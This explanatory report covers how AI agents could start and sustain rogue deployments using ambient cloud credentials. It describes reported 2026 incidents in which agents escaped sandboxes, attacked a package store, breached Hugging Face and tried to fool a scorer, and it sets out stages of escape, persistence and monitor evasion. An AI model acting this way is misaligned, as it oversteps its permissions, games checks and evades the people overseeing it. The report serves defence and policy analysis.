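| Nobody notices and removes them in time | Doubtful beyond days or weeks | Plausible for a few copies, and barely tested |

#### Reaching the authority

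80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that agents working for an employee of an AI company can usually use that person's normal tools, including the ones that start cloud jobs. Many people in technology companies also let agents act without asking permission at each step. Such an agent can obtain about as much computing power as the employee could.

Model weights are an exception at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people have to approve access to them. This is a good defence against ambient authority in particular, because a token taken from one employee's environment can authenticate only that employee. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

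The evidence from outside AI companies is patchier. Unit 42 found that a default identity on Google's agent platform could read all of a customer's stored files, but did not report that it could start machines. An agent with only those reported permissions would have had far more access than it needed, but no machine on which to run a copy of itself.

#### Using it, and for how long

Agents do use authority they were not meant to use. In one example from 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem with GPT-3.5, using a supplied password, but the account had run out of credit. Claude acknowledged that the task called for GPT-3.5, noted that the scorer checked only the answers, and searched online until it found someone offering a different model for free.

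80,000 Hours considers this kind of shortage the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. Agents usually work under a limit on computing power, and more would help them finish their tasks. But an agent that wants extra machines for a task has no obvious use for them once the task is over. The motive METR documented is therefore a much better explanation of how a rogue deployment might start than of why it would continue.

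Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that training an agent on tasks may instil goals at several levels: to succeed at the present task, to repeat whatever worked before, and to gain abilities that bring success in general. An agent with the last goal would have a reason to keep its machines after the task ended. The July 2026 agents' general interest in credentials is some evidence for such a goal, but it is hard to tell whether they would have wanted any credentials once the test was over.

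A rogue deployment might also continue without a lasting motive. Suppose the agent that summarizes logs starts ten helper agents on new machines, finishes the summary, and never shuts them down. If nobody knew about the helpers, they would fit METR's definition for as long as they kept working. But they would be easy to stop, because they would have no reason to resist.

#### Something to run a model on

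AI companies have plenty of hardware suitable for a rogue deployment by an internal agent. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent at Anthropic could have used the normal process for setting up long-running jobs to gain enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. Anthropic was fixing such gaps as people found them. One copy is very little compared with the company's approved use. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which studies how these companies delegate research to AI, quotes Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents working there at any one time in August 2026.

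For an external deployment, Air and colleagues list two further barriers. A frontier model would have to take or recreate its own weights, and it might need specialized hardware to run them. They expect both barriers to fall because smaller public models are improving quickly, and an agent could train a small model to imitate a larger one or use a different model.

If the deployment used a different model, only the agent's instructions, notes and tools would carry over. METR's definition does not require the new agents to run on the same model as the old ones, so this could still be a rogue deployment. But the replacement might be less capable, and it might not share the first agent's aims. It could read the notes and decide to do something else or do nothing.

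#### Outlasting the task

An agent can keep running after its task ends or its token expires, as long as its machine stays on, which requires someone to keep paying for it. A developer already pays for its own hardware. Elsewhere, an ambient credential lets a copy of the agent run on another company's cloud account without earning money to cover the bill.

This is a considerable advantage, because agents have been bad at earning money. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000, and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. At November prices, $5,000 would rent an eight-chip machine for less than three days. A copy that lost its borrowed account would have to find another quickly, or move to a device it could use for free.

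#### Going unnoticed

An agent hiding inside a company has to get many things right in a row. According to 80,000 Hours, it must keep its credentials working, set up backups and communicate with them, while cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring track what it does. If someone investigates, those records have to be consistent with one another. In METR's tests, agents made obvious mistakes at this kind of work and gave incoherent justifications. Anthropic's best internal models were also close to chance at distinguishing good plans for avoiding the company's monitors from bad ones.

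David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, estimated that its staff would catch a misbehaving model within a few days, or at most weeks, and could then find and undo most of what it had done. The July intrusion at OpenAI is a rough check on that estimate, though it involved a different company and newer models. OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access, which is within Rein's range.

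OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier, however, and had not understood how serious it was. Noticing an agent's activity helps little if people mistake it for ordinary work, and that mistake gets easier as the number of approved agents grows. Ten extra agents at Anthropic in August would have been one in 3,000 of the agents there. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, warned that companies which automate AI research will have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and will rely on explanations written by AI to understand what is happening. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, argued that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are already getting worse.

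An external deployment would escape the best of these tools, which is reading the model's reasoning. A developer can do this on its own machines, but not for a copy running unnoticed in someone else's cloud. The cloud's owner would see a machine running a language model, as many legitimate machines do. The bill might reveal the copy, particularly on a small account.

### The objection that the owner can switch it off

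Every ambient credential depends on a system that someone else controls. The account owner can remove the role's permissions, the cloud provider can close the account, and the developer can stop the model. A sceptic can fairly argue that a deployment relying on these credentials would last only until one of them intervened, however clever its agents were.

One reply is that owners don't revoke access without a reason. They have to notice the problem, trace it to the right credential, and be confident enough to act, since revoking a shared role also stops the legitimate work that uses it. METR's stolen model key worked for three weeks because its heavy usage looked normal.

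The other reply is that an agent with broad credentials may be able to reach the systems its owner would use to detect a rogue deployment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an agent able to run code, use internal tools and communicate with other systems could compromise the infrastructure that hosts it. The July agents obtained credentials for part of OpenAI's security monitoring, but OpenAI still found and stopped them, so having such access does not mean an agent controls what defenders know.

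Speed also matters, because revocation should work easily if the owner notices and removes the access before the agent gains another way in. At Hugging Face, the agents spread to several clusters before the company revoked its credentials, but they still lost their access once it did. To survive a thorough clean-up, an agent needs a way in that the responders never find, and acting quickly does not guarantee that.

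The objection is strongest against an internal deployment that the company already suspects. The company controls the hardware, the network and the model, and can rebuild all three. The objection is almost as strong against an external agent that depends on a hosted model, because the model's provider can stop the agent by cancelling one key, even if it has spread to a hundred machines.

The replies are strongest before anyone suspects anything, particularly when an agent has inherited the permissions of an employee who works on security or infrastructure. They are also strong once copies have their own weights and run in many places, because each owner can remove only the copies on its own machines, and household devices may have no administrator. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes an exchange in which the major model and cloud providers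 would detect and disrupt offensive agents together. Without something like it, each provider sees only part of a scattered deployment.

Ambient credentials are therefore much better suited to sustaining an internal rogue deployment than an external one. They can supply everything a small internal deployment needs, but an external deployment becomes less vulnerable to revocation only as it relies on them less.

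### Attempts to order the stages

A public threat matrix for loss of control lists six stages by which an agent could reach lasting independence: discovery, evading defences, acquiring resources, exfiltration, replication and persistence. An agent might overlap these stages or take them in another order. The matrix's format comes from the tables that security teams use to catalogue attackers' methods. Its author, a cybersecurity practitioner, describes it as a first version and far from complete.

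The matrix divides the stages into 25 techniques and rates how fully agents have demonstrated each one, mostly in controlled tests. Four techniques, including finding credentials, have the top rating, which means agents have completed them from start to finish. None of the seven persistence techniques has that rating, and four of them are the author's own proposals with no evidence yet. This agrees with METR's finding that agents could start a rogue deployment more easily than they could defend one.

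The matrix's ratings go out of date quickly. For example, it rates self-replication in a chain, where each copy makes the next without outside help, as only theoretical, although Air and colleagues have demonstrated it.

The order of its steps also fits external rogue deployments better than internal ones. For a model whose weights are private, it puts exfiltration before replication, which is right for an agent leaving its developer. An internal deployment could skip both and go straight from acquiring resources to persistence, so a defender who watched only for stolen weights would miss it.

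*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), sets out five warning levels based on evidence of lost control rather than on an agent's progress. At Level 0, the lowest, nobody has observed any sign of lost control in research, testing or real use. Such a scale can help a government judge when to worry, but it is less useful to a company deciding which permission to remove.

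### How close July 2026 came

Researchers and commentators who agree on most of the facts still disagree about whether OpenAI's agents went rogue. Astral Codex Ten argues that they did. It accepts that the agents were, in a sense, doing what OpenAI told them to do, but argues that misalignment was always going to work this way, because an agent can pursue its assigned goal by means nobody wanted. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

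Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American, "Was this really running amok? No." SANS Internet Storm Center cautions that a test with reduced refusals does not show normal behaviour.

Astral Codex Ten also reports that Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves from a rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July agents mostly fall in the first group. They escaped their sandboxes, but the models stayed on OpenAI's servers. The agents tried hard to fool the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

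This year's incidents look more alarming by the standard of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which calls an event "bounded" loss of control if it could significantly affect US homeland security and reserves "strict" loss of control for human extinction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes the incidents as the first real-world series of bounded cases, all of which began with models in use inside AI companies. That judgement is compatible with Hammond's, because an event can count as bounded even if developers can shut down every agent involved.

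The Institute for Security and Technology (IST)'s *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* finds the same warning signs, including unauthorized acquisition of resources, in the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported. IST asks whether the leading laboratories have all crossed the same capability threshold.

Forecasts also differ. Platformer quotes a prediction that frontier agents will likely be able to establish a rogue deployment in six months. They might then bring newer models into the group and compromise the company's security and monitoring to protect it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that July might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". Her worry makes sense if later agents are better at hiding, since even a more serious incident might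 then be harder to detect.

Of the five premises, the July agents clearly met those about reaching excess authority and using it, and nobody removed them for eleven days. They did not meet the premise about running a model. People at OpenAI had started all of these agents and knew they were running, but not what they were doing together. No published account describes an agent starting another one on computing power the group had taken. This was therefore not a rogue deployment on a strict reading of METR's definition, though it was a temporary one on a looser reading that counts unapproved cooperation between approved agents.

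The agents came closer to continuing after their task ended. Cotra, drawing on OpenAI's report, explains that on July 19, agents running on a different model built on what they read on the earlier message board and loaded altered versions of their target programs. The earlier agents had tried this and apparently failed.

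## Limiting and watching what an agent's credentials can do

A company can limit an agent's authority at five points: the identity it attaches to the agent's machine, the permissions that identity holds, the way the agent obtains each credential, the connections the machine can make, and the amount the account can spend. The table applies each safeguard separately to the agent that summarizes logs, whose machine has a role that can read logs, read all storage and start machines.

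| Safeguard | What the agent can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No identity on the machine | Read storage or start machines through the role | Misuse the logs that someone gives it, or use an old key left in a settings file |
| A role that covers only last night's logs | Open the payroll file or start machines through the role | Send the logs elsewhere, or use the old key |
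| A credential broker | Get access to storage or new machines without asking each time | Make a harmful request that the broker's rules allow |
| Restricted outbound connections | Send files straight to an outside site | Read all storage, start machines, and put confidential details in its summary |
| A cap on machines and spending | Start more or larger machines than the cap allows | Read all storage, and use any machines within the cap for another purpose |

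### Removing the ambient credential

The simplest safeguard is to attach no identity to the agent's machine. Each night, a separate program with its own identity can copy the previous night's logs into a folder for the agent. That program always does the same thing and doesn't act on what the logs contain, so it is much harder to mislead than the agent. But if the agent finds an error that began two nights ago, it can't fetch the earlier log.

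If other software on the machine needs the identity, an administrator can instead block the agent's process from reaching the metadata service. Providers also offer stricter versions of the service that require an extra step, which a program on the machine can complete but a request relayed through another service usually can't. These versions help against confused deputies, but not against an agent that can run commands on the machine.

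The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates the difference. According to Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring software, the agents first tried to make Hugging Face's servers query the metadata service, but a list of approved web addresses blocked those requests. The agents turned to the server's local files instead. Once they could run commands on a worker, the list no longer applied, and the metadata service issued them credentials. Blocking the service for the whole worker would have denied them those credentials, but not the worker's service account token, which proved far more useful.

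### Narrowing the credential

An administrator can give each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its task needs. InfoQ recommends a separate cloud account for each agent workload, so that a company can ban large machines or unneeded AI models there without affecting anything else. If the keys stolen from the agency with the $14,000 bill had worked only for the small model its chatbot used, the thieves could not have used expensive models, though they could still have run up a smaller bill.

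Narrow permissions worked at Hugging Face in July, when a cluster denied a GPT-5.6 agent's requests for stored secrets. But they don't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions its task requires.

They also take work to maintain. "Last night's logs" means different files every night. An administrator can permit the whole log folder, which may give the agent years of old logs it doesn't need, or have software update the permission daily. But software that can grant permissions holds a powerful credential of its own. Hartman gives a harder example, in which an agent reads a database for one operation and changes a deployment pipeline for the next, so a fixed role that covers both will be too broad for either.

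Short token lifetimes take much less work to adopt, because the standard libraries renew tokens automatically. Automatic renewal also means that short lifetimes do little against an agent that stays on its machine.

### Putting a broker between the agent and the cloud

A credential broker is a program that holds the real credentials and issues a temporary one for each action. Hartman proposed a design in an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The agent proves its identity to the broker and describes what it needs. The part of the broker that approves requests holds no credentials, and the part that holds them issues one only if it receives a signed approval. In Hartman's example, a token for reading performance figures lasts 60 seconds and is bound to the agent's identity, so a stolen copy would not work elsewhere.

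The broker approves low-risk requests automatically. For moderate-risk requests, it notifies a person and waits for approval. For administrative or destructive actions, it also requires that person to pass an extra login check. If the log agent requested four more machines, the broker could send the request to a manager, adding an approval step that the cloud's own permission check lacks.

Hartman argues that an attacker who took over the agent partway through a task would have one narrow token that expires within a minute. That is a large improvement over four permanent keys, but the agent can ask for more tokens. In Hartman's example, it legitimately needs the database and the chat system as well, so a misled agent could obtain access to each in turn unless the broker detected that the requests did not fit the task. The agent also writes the task description that the broker evaluates. A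 minute can also be long enough to do harm, since a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 7.5 gigabytes in that time, about ten times the size of the private file that agents took from a Hugging Face user.

A broker also concentrates credentials, as LiteLLM did. Splitting the broker in two helps, although someone who controlled the part that decides on requests could still approve ones it should refuse. Security tools can also become confused deputies. Hartman cites a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud that two instructors at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, reported in 2024. Under certain conditions, the flaw could disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders, and Microsoft rated it critical.

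Hartman's article describes how the broker should work but gives no results from a trial. In practice, every action would have to wait for a decision, and someone would have to answer the requests that need human approval. If there were too many of these requests, people might start approving them without reading them.

### Restricting outbound connections

An outbound restriction lets a machine contact only the services its task requires. For the log agent, these might be the log store and the provider of its language model. The agent could no longer upload the payroll file to an outside site, but it could still include salaries in the summary.

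Agents can use any connection that remains for more than its designers intended. Besides the package store, some of OpenAI's research workloads could use a web cache, a service that fetched internet content under central controls. In May 2026, agents used the cache to write to the web as well as read it. They created a repository on Hugging Face with tokens they had found online, then set up a relay there for further requests.

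Closing one route may not be enough either. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store on July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About a day and a half later, agents got through using another flaw. OpenAI eventually removed the store from this environment.

### Capping machines and spending

Quotas and bans on expensive machine types take effect before the money is spent, whereas budget alerts rely on delayed billing data. Each set of machines the DN42 agent started had 240 virtual processors in total. A quota of 48 would have limited it to one machine, which would still have been fast enough for its planned scan.

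InfoQ also quotes an AWS consultant, Tobias Schmidt, who recommends setting alerts for when a large machine starts rather than for how much it costs. The DN42 agent spent about $270 an hour on average. If someone had received an alert and stopped the agent within ten minutes, the bill would have been about $45 at that rate, and probably less, because the agent kept adding machines. Such an alert only helps if someone is available to act on it, while a quota works at any hour.

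Automatic budget controls are slower. Another practitioner quoted by InfoQ points out that a thief with a stolen key can spend for hours before the controls take effect, which was long enough to run up the entire $14,000.

Caps can also stop legitimate work halfway. If the logs are ten times their usual size after an outage, the agent may need extra machines on the night when the company most wants its summary. Spending caps also don't limit what the agent can read.

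### The case that tight limits make agents less useful

Companies use agents partly because they can't list every step of a job in advance. A permission system that requires such a list removes some of the benefit of using an agent, and there is evidence that this happens in practice.

On May 8, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files linked from Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it could not complete the task honestly, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent attacked the package store in an unsuccessful attempt to get online. The incident supports matching limits to tasks and training agents to report when they are blocked. It gives weaker support for removing the limits, since an agent that attacks a package store to finish a spreadsheet should not have more access.

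After the July intrusion, OpenAI initially denied its research workloads all outbound access, and it restores its research models to use one workload at a time. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on the incident, reports that OpenAI expects tighter security in its test environment to slow its research while it fixes the flaws.

This evidence comes from individual cases and a company's own expectation, so it shows that safeguards have drawbacks but not how large they are. The drawbacks also differ greatly between safeguards. A ban on large machines would not have hindered the DN42 operator, because a $5 server could have done the job. In Goel's test, clearing secrets from the environment did not stop the agent from completing any of its tasks. Network restrictions and human approvals are likely to hinder agents more, especially in research, where an agent often learns what it needs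 only after starting.

### Detecting misuse of a valid credential

An agent can misuse any authority it keeps, so companies also need to watch how it uses its credentials. Misuse is difficult to detect because the credentials are genuine. Elastic notes that an attacker's commands on a compromised worker may appear in the records as the activity of a legitimate service account.

Detectors therefore look for unusual use. For example, Elastic's rules flag a temporary credential used from several network addresses, or an account that reads many secrets in quick succession. Elastic advises customers to keep such alerts on even for approved agents. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded and followed skilled steps with malformed commands. Human attackers are less likely to do this, but Elastic recommends treating these signs only as supporting evidence.

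Elastic, which sells the products that run these rules, replayed the intrusion using public information and mock data. The replay shows how its software would organize the alerts, but not whether the rules would have caught the real agents in time. Elastic does not claim complete coverage.

Google's alert for AI agents that try to fetch a token from the metadata service is more specific. It identifies the deployed agent responsible, and Google tells the customer to check that agent's settings and logs. Google rates the alert low severity by default and gives no figures for how many harmful requests it misses or how many harmless ones it flags.

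The low severity makes sense because ordinary software requests these tokens all the time. Suppose one agent session in 10,000 involves misuse, and a detector flags all of those sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would flag 100 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one alert in 100 would be real, too few for a company to keep treating every alert as an emergency. The detector would also miss tokens read from a file or an environment variable, because the agent doesn't have to request those from the metadata service.

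A canary credential, a fake key placed where an intruder might look, produces fewer false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. In Hartman's design, when an agent tries to use one, the broker revokes all of the agent's credentials, isolates its sessions and alerts the security team. This would catch a log agent that tried a stray key from a settings file, but not one that used its own role to open the payroll file.

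### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI's plan assumes that agents will sometimes defeat one of its controls. In July, the network controls blocked a direct connection, but agents got around them through the package store. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in a virtual machine, with one set of network restrictions at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that this code can reach.

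OpenAI is also broadening its monitoring. It is establishing a common standard for recording identity activity, network activity and infrastructure changes across its research environments. It is adding more sensors on individual machines, tripwires (decoys that should attract only an intruder), and automated tests that check whether the controls still work.

OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts reach someone at any hour, and staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false are expected to pause the activity. Staff had let the test continue after the June alert about the agents' scanning, and the pause rule addresses that failure, which better detection alone would not have fixed.

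When OpenAI published its technical report, it was still developing a tool to find and stop evaluations across the whole organization, and a way to end them automatically if nobody answered an alert.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. It also ran "auto-review" on records of the incident. In this feature of its coding product, another model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

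These claims are retrospective, since OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. Its report gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary work, and an agent facing the new controls might have behaved differently. The tests are good evidence that the monitors can recognize behaviour like July's, but weaker evidence that they would recognize a new kind of incident.

### Who can cut an agent off

The operator can stop the program that runs the agent. The account owner can remove the agent's permissions and shut down any machines it has started, which is easier if the agent has a separate account. The cloud provider can suspend the account, and the company that hosts the language model can refuse further requests. But each of them first needs to know that something is wrong.

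Each can also stop only part of the activity. If the model's host cuts off the log agent, the agent can't choose any more actions, but the four machines it started will keep running at the company's expense. If the account owner shuts down the machines, an agent running elsewhere can continue.

US lawmakers have focused on the model's developer. Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, adds that a developer would have to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce answers).

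*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned a company at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. Companies would have 15 days to report certain incidents, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for a company that ignored an emergency order.

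The bill's reportable incidents include at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) that the bill defines such a scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition could cover an agent that uses credentials nobody meant it to have.

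But the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July intrusion began in a test, and the model mainly responsible was not on sale, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Lieu and Moran cited the intrusion when they introduced the bill, but they had not written it in response. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

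Congress is considering other proposals, and none of them had become law by December 4.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require large developers to be able to stop their systems, and let Homeland Security order it | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Create a separate kill switch requirement | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
| SAFE AI Act | Have government staff test models before internal or outside use, and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders | Discussion draft |
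| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Set up independent evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised after its original introduction in the House |

Senator John Kennedy tried to advance the Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, as Touchberry reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026).

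The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering what happened in July, because it would apply to models that a developer uses only internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position might be able to claim damages. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of the three proposals that would create a new regulator. The Commerce Secretary could issue halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force.
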